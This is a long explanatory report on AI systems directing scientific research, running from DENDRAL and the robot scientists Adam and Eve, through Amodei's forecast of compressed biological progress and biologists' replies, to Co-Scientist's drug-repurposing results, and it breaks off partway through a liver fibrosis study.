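# AI as the director of scientific research in biotechnology, robotics and energy

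## What does it mean for AI to direct research?

AI-directed research is scientific work in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes the decisions that a senior scientist normally makes: which question to pursue, what might explain the observations so far, which experiment to run next, and what the result means. Scientists have long used computers to analyse data and control instruments while deciding for themselves what to study and what to conclude. Handing those decisions to AI is a larger step, and some forecasts of how AI could change the world depend on it. Computer scientists have been trying to automate parts of this work since the 1960s.

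*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition applies regardless of how a system works or how closely it resembles a human mind. The AI Clarity team at Convergence Analysis, which compared definitions in the literature, points out that even a narrow system could qualify if it revolutionised energy production.

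*Generative AI* produces new text, computer code, designs or plans, whereas other models only classify or predict. A *large language model* (LLM) is a generative model trained on very large amounts of text. An *agent* is a model that plans and carries out a multi-step task using tools such as web search, code or laboratory software. An LLM might suggest an experiment in reply to a question, while an agent might look up the protocol, write the instructions for a robot, read the measurements and decide what to try next.

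### The research loop

Experimental research is a loop in which a scientist forms a hypothesis, tests it with an experiment, revises it based on the result and starts again. Ross King, a computer scientist who builds laboratory robots, gives a simple example in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*. Yeast cells make an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) called 2-aminoadipate transaminase. Biologists knew that the enzyme existed and that its reaction might be a good target for antifungal drugs, but they didn't know which yeast gene holds the instructions for building it. They did know the corresponding gene in the brown rat. Proteins with similar sequences often share an ancestor and may still do the same job, so it made sense to search the yeast genome for sequences like the rat's. The search found three genes.

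The hypothesis for each of the three genes was that it encodes the enzyme. If so, yeast without that gene should grow a little differently when its food contains chemicals that take part in the enzyme's reaction. The test was to grow strains that each lacked one of the genes, with and without those chemicals, and compare them with ordinary yeast. The differences were small, and telling them from noise took careful statistics. All three genes turned out to encode the enzyme, which probably explains why nobody had identified them before, because biologists usually expect one gene for one function.

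A robot did this work, but a graduate student would have gone through the same steps. The table shows how few of them a predictive tool takes over, using AlphaFold as the example. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up.

| Step | In the yeast example | Who does it if AlphaFold is the only AI |
|---|---|---|
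| Choose a question | Which gene encodes the enzyme? | People |
| Form hypotheses | Three yeast genes resemble the rat gene | People, with predicted shapes of the candidate proteins as extra evidence |
| Design an experiment | Compare strains that lack each gene, with and without the relevant chemicals | People |
| Run it | Grow the strains for several days and measure them | People, or machines that follow their instructions |
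| Interpret the result | Decide whether small differences in growth are real, and what they imply | People |
| Revise and repeat | Update the picture of yeast metabolism and pick the next question | People |

AlphaFold is very good at predicting protein structures. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, a free resource that Google DeepMind runs with the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI, holds more than 260 million predictions. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that a prediction takes minutes or hours and gives researchers a starting point for experiments that might otherwise have taken months or years. DeepMind has now dissolved the dedicated team, having largely accomplished the task it set. How proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them are still open problems.

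Even a confident prediction needs checking. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions with maps of the same proteins from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely. But where AlphaFold's confidence score was moderate to high, about 7 percent of the side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from a protein's backbone) clearly conflicted with the experimental data. The equivalent figure for two separate crystal structures of the same protein was 2 percent. The paper recommends treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses", which puts them near the start of the loop, before the experiment.

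### King's four classes

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey by King (August 2026), sorts scientific AI systems into four classes. One class, the *AI scientific assistant*, supports one or more research activities, such as literature search, data analysis or prediction, under close human direction. AlphaFold fits this class because people give it the problem, the format of the answer, the training data and the measure of success.

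An *agentic scientific system* plans and carries out a computational project of many steps. It may generate an idea, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the output and draft a report. Unlike an assistant, it plans each next step without having to be told. The work need not involve physical experiments or equipment.

A *self-driving laboratory* is an automated laboratory in which software uses the results of each round of physical experiments to choose the next round, within a domain that people have fixed in advance. A robot that pipettes samples from a fixed list does not count, because the results do not affect what it does next.

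Such a laboratory can be excellent at finding the temperature and ingredients that give the highest yield without having any hypothesis about why they do. King's definition of an *AI scientist* requires such a hypothesis. The system uses background knowledge to explain observations, proposes rival explanations, picks experiments that would distinguish between them, runs those experiments and revises its beliefs, all with a stated degree of autonomy.

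The classes overlap, and a product's name doesn't determine its class. A 2024 system called The AI Scientist automated machine-learning research from idea to finished manuscript, but King classes it as an agentic system that is confined to software and produces mostly incremental insights. His definition of an AI scientist allows computational experiments, so the distinction depends partly on a judgement about how much real hypothesis testing the system does.

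King grades autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0, AI is an ordinary computational tool. At level 3, it runs the loop by itself, but people set the question and the range of possible experiments. A level 4 system runs a whole research programme within a broad domain and forms its own subsidiary questions. A level 5 system also identifies the important problems and invents new concepts and methods. The scale measures only how much people intervene. King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

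In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also describe a progression from task-level assistants to increasingly autonomous "machine scientists", but they expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results.

### DENDRAL, Adam and Eve

Machines took on parts of the loop long before LLMs. DENDRAL, which began at Stanford University in 1965, worked out the structure of unknown molecules from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted such a program for NASA's search for life on Mars, where a probe might meet compounds that nobody had catalogued. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, recall that the program never flew because NASA froze the design of its Viking mission before any space-ready computer was powerful enough to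 run it.

DENDRAL's central procedure listed every arrangement of a given set of atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow. The program then applied rules of thumb, which its programmers had gathered in long interviews with expert chemists, to discard implausible arrangements and find the one that best matched the data. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, it was faster than an expert and about as accurate. After more than a decade of work, however, it could still handle only certain families of compounds, and it advised chemists without replacing them. King calls DENDRAL the world's first expert system (a program that reasons from the coded knowledge of specialists). Lindsay and colleagues, who include its makers, consider that debatable and claim only that it was the first application of AI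 to a problem of scientific reasoning.

DENDRAL formed hypotheses about data that people gave it, but it ran no experiments. Most other early discovery programs did not "close the loop", as *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) puts it. They did not feed their results back into their models or design the next experiment.

Adam, the robot in the yeast example, directed research. King's group at Aberystwyth University commissioned it at the end of 2005. It was an automated laboratory about the size of an office cubicle, with a freezer full of yeast strains, incubators, liquid-handling machines and robotic arms. It could start about 1,000 growth experiments a day. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to identify enzymes with no known gene. It then proposed candidate genes by comparing yeast with other organisms,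 as it did with the rat to find the three yeast genes.

The software also had to choose which experiments to run. It gave each hypothesis a probability and each experiment a cost, then looked for the series of experiments that would eliminate all but one hypothesis at the lowest expected cost. Finding the best series is computationally very hard, so Adam used an approximation. The team had already tried intelligent experiment selection on an earlier robot scientist. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reported that this method was competitive with human performance, and that it cost about a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random.

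Adam produced 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported them. King's team checked the conclusions against other sources and with experiments by hand, and found that seven were already known, 12 were new to science and one appeared wrong. In the case of the apparent mistake, Adam's growth data were consistent with a certain gene encoding the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same data. The model did not represent that kind of regulation, so Adam could not include this alternative among its hypotheses.

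King describes the discoveries as modest. The hardware and software often broke down and needed a technician, and when he wrote for Scientific American he knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce the results. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers had helped build the metabolic model and designed the basic format of the experiments before Adam began. Adam then went from hypothesis to tested conclusion by itself.

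The next robot, Eve, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe how it worked:

1. Eve tests a random portion of a chemical library against a biological target, much as conventional drug screening does.
2. It retests the hits to weed out false positives.
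3. Its software fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure.
4. The software picks untested compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. Eve tests them, and the software refits the model.

In one run, Eve screened 4,800 compounds and then repeated the last part of this cycle three times, with 96 chosen compounds each time. People had defined the problem and designed the tests, and they had to start some of the programs by hand. Eve had no equipment for making new molecules, so it could only choose from the compounds already in stock.

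The main finding was that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. Eve's conventional screening modes produced that result, not its learning loop. The evidence that the loop saves money comes from a simulation, in which the team replayed results from a complete screen as if the software were choosing compounds one batch at a time. In the example shown, testing between a third and a half of the library cost the least.

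King regards Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. He has a stake in this account, since both robots are his. But the two robots show that software was choosing and interpreting physical experiments well before anyone connected an LLM to a laboratory.

### What language models added

Adam could not reason about anything outside its hand-built model. Moving it to another branch of biology would have meant writing a new model, new rules for generating hypotheses and new software for the instruments. LLMs remove much of that labour because, in many fields, they can read papers written in ordinary language, write and debug code, and work from an unfamiliar instrument's documentation. An agent built on an LLM can also break a goal into subtasks, inspect its intermediate results and change its plan. King's examples include Coscientist, a 2023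 system that combined LLMs with document search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks.

Adam reasoned in formal logic, so its makers could trace a conclusion back to the facts and measurements behind it. LLM-based systems are broader, but they can generate false statements, invented references and plausible hypotheses with no experimental support, and in a physical laboratory a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. In August 2026, King judged that no existing system matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. People still chose the domain and largely determined the instruments, objectives and permissible actions.

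### AI as principal investigator

A principal investigator is the scientist who heads a laboratory, and typically spends more time deciding what others should do than doing experiments. In the scenario the rest of this report examines, AI takes that job. It reads the literature, picks questions, compares rival hypotheses and designs experiments. Robots carry them out, or human technicians do where robots lack the dexterity, and the AI uses the results to plan the next round. This is level 4 on King's scale if people still set the broad goals, the resources and the ethical limits, and level 5 if the AI also decides which problems matter. Experiments would still take time, however quickly the AI planned them. A typical growth experiment on Adam, for example, ran for four days. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, nevertheless argues that AI in this role could compress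 decades of biological progress into years.

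## Why might AI compress decades of discovery into years?

The argument comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what the world could look like if AI development goes well. It predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". That would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, describes the forecast as a guess that could easily be wrong. But he gives reasons for it, and the history of biology offers a way to test them.

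The 5 to 10 years begin when *powerful AI* arrives, which Amodei defines as an AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It has no body, but it can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, such as ordering materials, giving people instructions or operating laboratory equipment. It can also work on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy could think and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together.

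In biology, such an AI would be a "virtual biologist". Amodei compares it to a principal investigator who tells graduate students which experiments to run. He says people most often misunderstand him as describing a tool for analysing data. Better analysis adds little when the dataset is poor, but a virtual biologist could order a better experiment or invent a better instrument.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

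1. Powerful AI will do nearly everything that biologists do, including directing experiments.
2. A few discoveries, mostly new tools and methods, drive more than half of the progress in biology. About one arrives each year.
3. The supply of talented, creative researchers is the main limit on these discoveries, so a great deal more talent could make them come at least ten times as often.
4. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.
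5. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.
6. Powerful AI could therefore deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

The discoveries Amodei has in mind include the gene-editing method CRISPR, better microscopes, cheap DNA sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes immune cells to attack cancer. Most of them let biologists measure or alter living things in ways they couldn't before, so one discovery can speed up work in many fields. His estimates that there is about one such discovery a year, and that together they account for more than half of progress, are impressions. He doesn't count past discoveries or explain how to measure their share of progress.

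The estimate depends heavily on the claim that other progress follows from these discoveries. Suppose the discoveries account for half of progress and speed up tenfold, while the other half continues at its current pace. Biology as a whole would then move five and a half times as fast, making about 27 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time only if the ordinary work of applying new tools sped up about as much as inventing them.

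### Returns to intelligence

The tenfold figure is a claim about *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much faster or better a task goes when more or better thinking goes into it. Amodei borrows the idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that similarly limit progress once intelligence is plentiful.

| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
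|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | Tests on cells that replace slower tests on animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | New instruments, such as a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly | In biology, tools that isolate or control one part of a complicated system |
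| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the requirements for clinical trials | Better trials, or science that makes some of them unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

In biology, Amodei expects the main obstacles to be slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with human constraints mattering most once a treatment reaches clinical trials. Complexity makes the data ambiguous, because so much happens in a cell at once that an experiment rarely isolates the process of interest.

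Amodei expects obstacles to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by inventing a quicker test. He therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that biology's major discoveries have high returns to intelligence. A very small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. And they often came from small projects that seemed unpromising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. He uses CRISPR as an example of a delayed discovery, but its history is relevant to all three reasons.

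### How scientists found CRISPR

Many bacteria defend themselves against viruses with a system called CRISPR. A bacterium stores fragments of viral DNA in its own genome. It copies the fragments into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and the RNA guides a cutting protein such as Cas9 to any DNA that matches. A researcher can cut a genome at a chosen place by supplying RNA that matches it. When the cell repairs the cut, it can disable a gene or insert a new sequence.

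The geneticist Eric Lander reconstructed the history of CRISPR in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). At the time, he directed the Broad Institute, which was fighting a legal battle over CRISPR patents. Vence reported in *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed* that his article did not disclose this potential conflict of interest. His account of who deserves credit for the final steps therefore needs more caution than the order in which the papers appeared.

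| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group mentions an odd repeated sequence in the bacterium *E. coli* |
| 1993 | Francisco Mojica, a graduate student in Spain, reports similar repeats in a microbe from salt marshes |
| 2005 | Mojica and two French groups separately report that DNA between the repeats comes from viruses and other invaders |
| 2007 | Scientists at Danisco, a maker of dairy cultures, and their colleagues show that bacteria become immune by adding viral fragments |
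| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that CRISPR targets DNA, and suggest using it to edit genomes |
| 2010 | Sylvain Moineau's group shows that Cas9 cuts DNA at precise positions |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and colleagues describe a second RNA that the system needs |
| 2012 | Virginijus Siksnys's group, and Charpentier with Jennifer Doudna, programme Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube |
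| 2013 | Feng Zhang's and George Church's groups report editing the genomes of human cells |

The spread of CRISPR supports Amodei's emphasis on tools. By 2005, a company had already used proteins called zinc-finger nucleases to correct a disease-causing mutation in human cells. But those proteins were slow and difficult to make, whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA for each target. Within three years of Zhang's paper, a non-profit distributor had received more than 25,000 requests for his materials.

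### Would more talent have found it sooner?

Zhang's career fits the claim that the same people make discoveries repeatedly. Before his work on CRISPR, he had helped develop optogenetics, a way of making neurons fire with light, and adapted an earlier family of gene-editing proteins for use in mammals. Optogenetics is also on Amodei's list.

Luck alone would rarely lead the same researcher to more than one major discovery. The United States has more than 500,000 life-science researchers, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. If fifty major discoveries fell at random among that many people, the chance of anyone making two would be about a quarter of one percent. Skill could explain repeated success, but so could the money, students and equipment that early success brings, which make the next success more likely. If those resources mattered more than skill, more intelligence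 would help less.

Much of the early CRISPR work had aims other than gene editing. Lander describes a dozen or so central figures, working in twelve cities, and WBUR's *'Heroes Of CRISPR'* (2016) quotes him as saying that many of the contributors were near the start of their careers. Mojica wanted to understand a strange microbe, a French group wanted to trace biological weapons, and Danisco's scientists wanted to protect yogurt cultures from viruses. A brilliant scientist who set out in 1993 to invent a gene-editing tool would have had little reason to look in any of these places. Millions of AI researchers could look in many more places than people can, but much of that advantage would come from their number, and they would still need laboratories to follow up what they found.

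Amodei's example of delay is also less clear than it sounds. He writes that people had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Biologists in the 1980s had seen only CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences. The function of these repeats remained unknown until 2003, when Mojica compared about 4,500 of the DNA fragments stored between them with databases of known DNA. Eighty-eight resembled known sequences, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids, pieces of DNA that can move between bacteria.

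Mojica had tried the same comparison before and found nothing, but the databases had since grown. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants*, a review of the technology, likewise attributes the long mystery to missing sequence data. Even a clever researcher cannot identify a virus by comparing a fragment with a database that doesn't contain that virus.

Other prerequisites were missing too. Biologists didn't find until the mid-1990s that cutting both strands of DNA in mammalian cells makes editing at that spot far more efficient. That finding gave them a strong reason to want a programmable cutter. Charpentier had noticed a possible RNA gene near the CRISPR sequence but found it hard to investigate until she teamed up with Vogel, who was using a new, much faster kind of sequencing.

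An anonymous biologist makes the general case for this explanation in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026). The post draws on essays by Mechanize, an AI company that also sponsored it. One of Mechanize's examples is the MRI scanner, which nobody could have manufactured in 1925 at any price. It needed a reliable supply of liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers, which became available over the next fifty years. Another is the modern process for making aluminium, which an American and a Frenchman discovered independently in 1886. If separate groups often make the same discovery at almost the same time, its date probably depends on when the prerequisites became available. Several CRISPR discoveries were also made almost simultaneously by different groups, although by 2012 the groups were learning from each other's work.

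Still, some of the delay was avoidable. Mojica spent 18 months getting his paper published, and four journals turned it down. Siksnys submitted his test-tube results two months before Charpentier and Doudna submitted theirs, but the first journal he tried rejected his paper within a week, and theirs was published before his.

The 2007 experiment used one well-studied strain of bacteria and two viruses, so a researcher who had guessed what CRISPR did might have tried something similar years earlier. Biologists had proposed several other functions, including gene regulation and DNA repair. A large team of AIs could have tested all the guesses in parallel. More talent might have brought CRISPR editing forward by several years, perhaps a decade, but probably not by the full 25 years.

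Some CRISPR research was done in small projects. Mojica had hardly any start-up money or laboratory space, and prepared his database searches with a word processor. John van der Oost, whose group in the Netherlands was first to programme CRISPR to target chosen viral genes, paid for the work from a grant he had won for something else.

These stories are subject to *survivorship bias*, drawing lessons only from the cases that succeeded. Many students have spent years on a puzzling piece of biology that led nowhere, and nobody writes about them. Without the failures, we can't tell whether small projects are especially likely to produce major discoveries or are just numerous. Mojica's work was also cheap partly because other scientists had filled the databases he searched.

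The CRISPR example suggests that better thinking can save years at some steps and very little time at others. It can't show that cleverer scientists could have made ten times as many such discoveries. That would take a study of many discoveries, including failed attempts, to see how often a lack of talent was the obstacle.

### Why not a century in one year?

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 in ten is the same average rate. Fitting the progress into one year is harder because of *latency*, the time a single experiment takes however well a scientist plans it, and *serial dependence*, the need to finish one step before designing the next.

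Extra intelligence and equipment can greatly increase the number of research projects under way, but each project still has a minimum length. Suppose a treatment needs six rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and building on the last. The work takes three years whether one laboratory or a thousand are available. Over ten years, a thousand laboratories could each complete three such projects, one after another, but in a single year none would get past the second round.

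Before researchers could confidently rebuild the CRISPR system in a test tube, they had to learn that it targets DNA, which protein cuts the DNA and which RNAs the system needs. Feng Zhang got a weak effect in human cells about two months after first hearing of CRISPR, then spent a year improving it. One version of the cutting protein, Cas9, clumped in the cell nucleus, so he tested others until he found one that spread out better. It would have been hard to predict which version would do so without testing them.

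AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing more informative experiments. *Riffing on Machines of Loving Grace*, a sympathetic response to Amodei, expects AI systems to be superhuman at planning experiments. Amodei assumes that some repetition will remain. For medicines, he imagines a few attempts of about a year each, which would fit within a decade. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, disputes that better drug design would shrink trials to a year. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will speed up science less than people might imagine, because smarter systems would run into the same limits.

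### Replies from biologists

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, wrote *Levers for Biological Progress* in November 2024 in reply to Amodei. He finds Amodei's vision inspiring and agrees about the main obstacles, but thinks Amodei mostly skips the general tools that biology needs in the near term. He argues that many of the bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational".

Inserting a gene into cells is routine in molecular biology, but it can take a week. Researchers copy the gene, paste it into a loop of DNA and get living cells to take it up. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Materials are also expensive. A protein made of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, so a single design costs about $300 at ten cents a letter. The price fell from about $20 a letter in 2000, but it stopped falling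 around 2020.

The complexity of living things also slows research. Biologists often can't tell whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a particular plant gene without trying it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth, while the rest seemed normal. An accurate computer model of a cell would let scientists do many experiments without waiting for real cells to grow. But McCarty points out that building the model first requires many more measurements of real cells.

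He also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse. One of Rodriques's laboratory projects kept failing, and his team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To catch such a problem, a robot would have to detect an unexpected oily film in a dish. An AI scientist that receives only the planned measurements could easily conclude that its hypothesis was wrong.

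Some of McCarty's suggestions support Amodei's case. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in less than half the time *E. coli* takes, so part of the waiting comes from the choice of organism. McCarty says people don't need AI to solve biology's bottlenecks, but that it would probably help them do so faster.

The possible savings vary widely. Faster-growing bacteria might shorten an experiment by a day or two. E11 Bio, a non-profit, hopes to map all the connections in a mouse brain for less than $100 million, compared with an earlier estimate of $10 billion.

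McCarty and Amodei disagree mainly about whether faster experiments or powerful AI will come first. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better data to build AI that is really useful in biology. Amodei starts by assuming that powerful AI already exists and expects it to invent the faster experimental methods. His order could work if general reasoning and existing knowledge are enough to find those methods, but progress will start much more slowly if AI needs large new biological datasets first.

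AlphaFold shows why data matter. Amodei offers it as a narrow proof of principle. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (August 2026) replies that DeepMind had a huge, standardised collection of protein structures to learn from, a clearly defined answer to produce and established ways to check it. No comparable collection exists for cancer.

Measuring the contents of a tumour cell also usually kills the cell, so scientists can't watch the same one evolve. A new method that McCarty describes, Live-seq, may help because it draws a tiny sample from a cell without killing it. Other measurements are harder to speed up. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long primates live.

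The anonymous biologist in Cremieux argues that slow sampling of real biology limits medical research even when cognitive labour is abundant. A perfect drug may exist among the 10<sup>60</sup> possible drug-like molecules, but that doesn't mean anyone could find it by reasoning. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could find cures without experiments. Amodei doesn't hold that view, and his case depends on how quickly new tools can make experiments faster and more informative.

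Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) still predicts many more drug candidates, larger effects and new kinds of therapy, though it says "we don't know exactly how" AI will accelerate biomedical innovation. In August he wrote that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

### Robotics, manufacturing and energy

*Machines of Loving Grace* mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy among the areas AI could benefit, but does not argue that they would speed up as much as biology. Amodei focuses on health, neuroscience, economic development, governance and the future of work. His 2026 essay names energy and materials science as fields that AI is likely to accelerate, but again uses biomedicine as its worked example.

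Extending the forecast to robotics and energy requires separate evidence. Amodei's case relies on the claims that a few tools drive most progress in biology, that talent limits their discovery, and that researchers can pursue many of them at once. These claims might not hold for robots, factories and power stations. He also considers medicine unusual because people generally do use new treatments once they are developed, however long that takes. Other technologies can work well and still have much less effect than they could, and he cites nuclear power as an example.

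## What have AI-generated hypotheses found in biology?

Amodei's virtual biologist would run whole research programmes. The AI systems that biologists have tested so far do less. They read papers and propose explanations or treatments, and some also analyse results, but people do the experiments. On 19 May 2026, the journal *Nature* published papers on two such systems, Google's Co-Scientist and the non-profit FutureHouse's Robin. Both suggested drugs that had the hoped-for effect on human cells in a dish. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the papers, notes that these drugs would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

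Most of the suggestions involve *drug repurposing*, which means finding a new use for an existing drug. Such drugs already have a safety record, and published papers may contain clues to a new use. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks a protein called BRAF. Researchers understood how the drug worked by 2010, but it took them another ten years to discover that blocking BRAF can also protect hearing. They found this by screening many compounds.

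### How Co-Scientist develops a hypothesis

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that all run on the same LLM, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. A scientist describes the research goal in ordinary language, including any constraints. The system turns this into criteria for judging hypotheses, such as novelty and feasibility.
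2. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
3. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards obvious failures, searches the web to check whether the remaining ideas are new, and breaks each idea into assumptions that it can check separately.
4. The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. The strongest ones go through a simulated debate before the agent picks a winner.
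5. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
6. The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

For example, suppose most reviews of a drug for a brain disease mention that it can't pass from the blood into the brain, but a few omit this problem. The Meta-review agent would instruct the Reflection agent to check for it every time. Another agent allocates computing power, and another groups similar hypotheses. At the end, the scientist gets a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview of possible research directions.

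The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system designed for chess. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points and gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them.

Across 203 research goals, Gemini rated hypotheses from late in a run higher than early ones. But Gemini also wrote the hypotheses, and its ratings don't depend on any experiment. For a more independent judgement, experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 of the goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If the experts had seen no difference between the four, each would have averaged 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say this evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

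Co-Scientist's Reflection agent judges novelty better when it can search the web. When the team showed it ideas that had already been published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. But Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall. It also has little information about failed experiments, because scientists often don't publish them.

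### Leukaemia drugs

The team gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked it to look for new uses across 34 types of cancer. They focused the laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of the top-ranked proposals and chose five drugs to test, favouring those that might act on several processes involved in relapse and drug resistance.

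Three of the five drugs inhibited the leukaemia cells: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. The experiments used four lines of leukaemia cells and one non-leukaemic line for comparison, with three independent repeats. Binimetinib, an existing melanoma drug, gave the most striking result. It had half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the leukaemia lines, but required far higher concentrations in the comparison line.

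Binimetinib also shows how little we can learn about patients from a cell test. In an earlier phase II trial, binimetinib alone did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet been treated, because it might affect how well chemotherapy works. The cell test used binimetinib alone, so it didn't test that idea. When the team later asked which patients might benefit, Co-Scientist picked frail people who had already had many treatments, a group that sounds much like the one in the phase II trial.

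It's also hard to say how impressive three out of five is. The oncologists had filtered the proposals, and the team didn't test a comparison set of drugs that oncologists chose without AI. Many drugs can harm cancer cells in a dish, so any sensible list of drugs might have produced some successes.

In a second test, Co-Scientist had to suggest drugs with no previous preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from its list, and one, KIRA6, had a substantial effect. The table shows the concentration at which KIRA6 reached half its maximum effect in each type of cell. A lower number means the cells were more sensitive.

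| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemic comparison | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the comparison cells, which might allow a dose that kills the KG-1a cells and spares the others. But two of the leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the comparison cells, so KIRA6 might suit only some forms of the disease. Other researchers had already studied the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia, though not with this compound, and Co-Scientist itself rated the idea's novelty as moderate.

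Drug combinations are a more natural use for such a system, because nobody can test them all. A list of 2,300 drugs contains more than 2.6 million pairs and about two billion sets of three. The team tested seven combinations that Co-Scientist proposed. The drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells they sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them.

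The savings in human time are easier to see. An expert spent less than an hour writing the request for drug combinations and about three hours reviewing the results. The scientists involved said the work would otherwise have taken them days or weeks.

### Liver fibrosis

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, compared drug targets chosen by Co-Scientist, an AI system, with targets chosen by a scientist. Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. The team asked Co-Scientist how *epigenomic* changes, which alter the chemical marks and packaging of DNA and so affect which genes a cell uses, might contribute to the disease. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein that add, remove or read such marks. Gary Peltz, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the study, chose two other targets from his reading of the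 literature.

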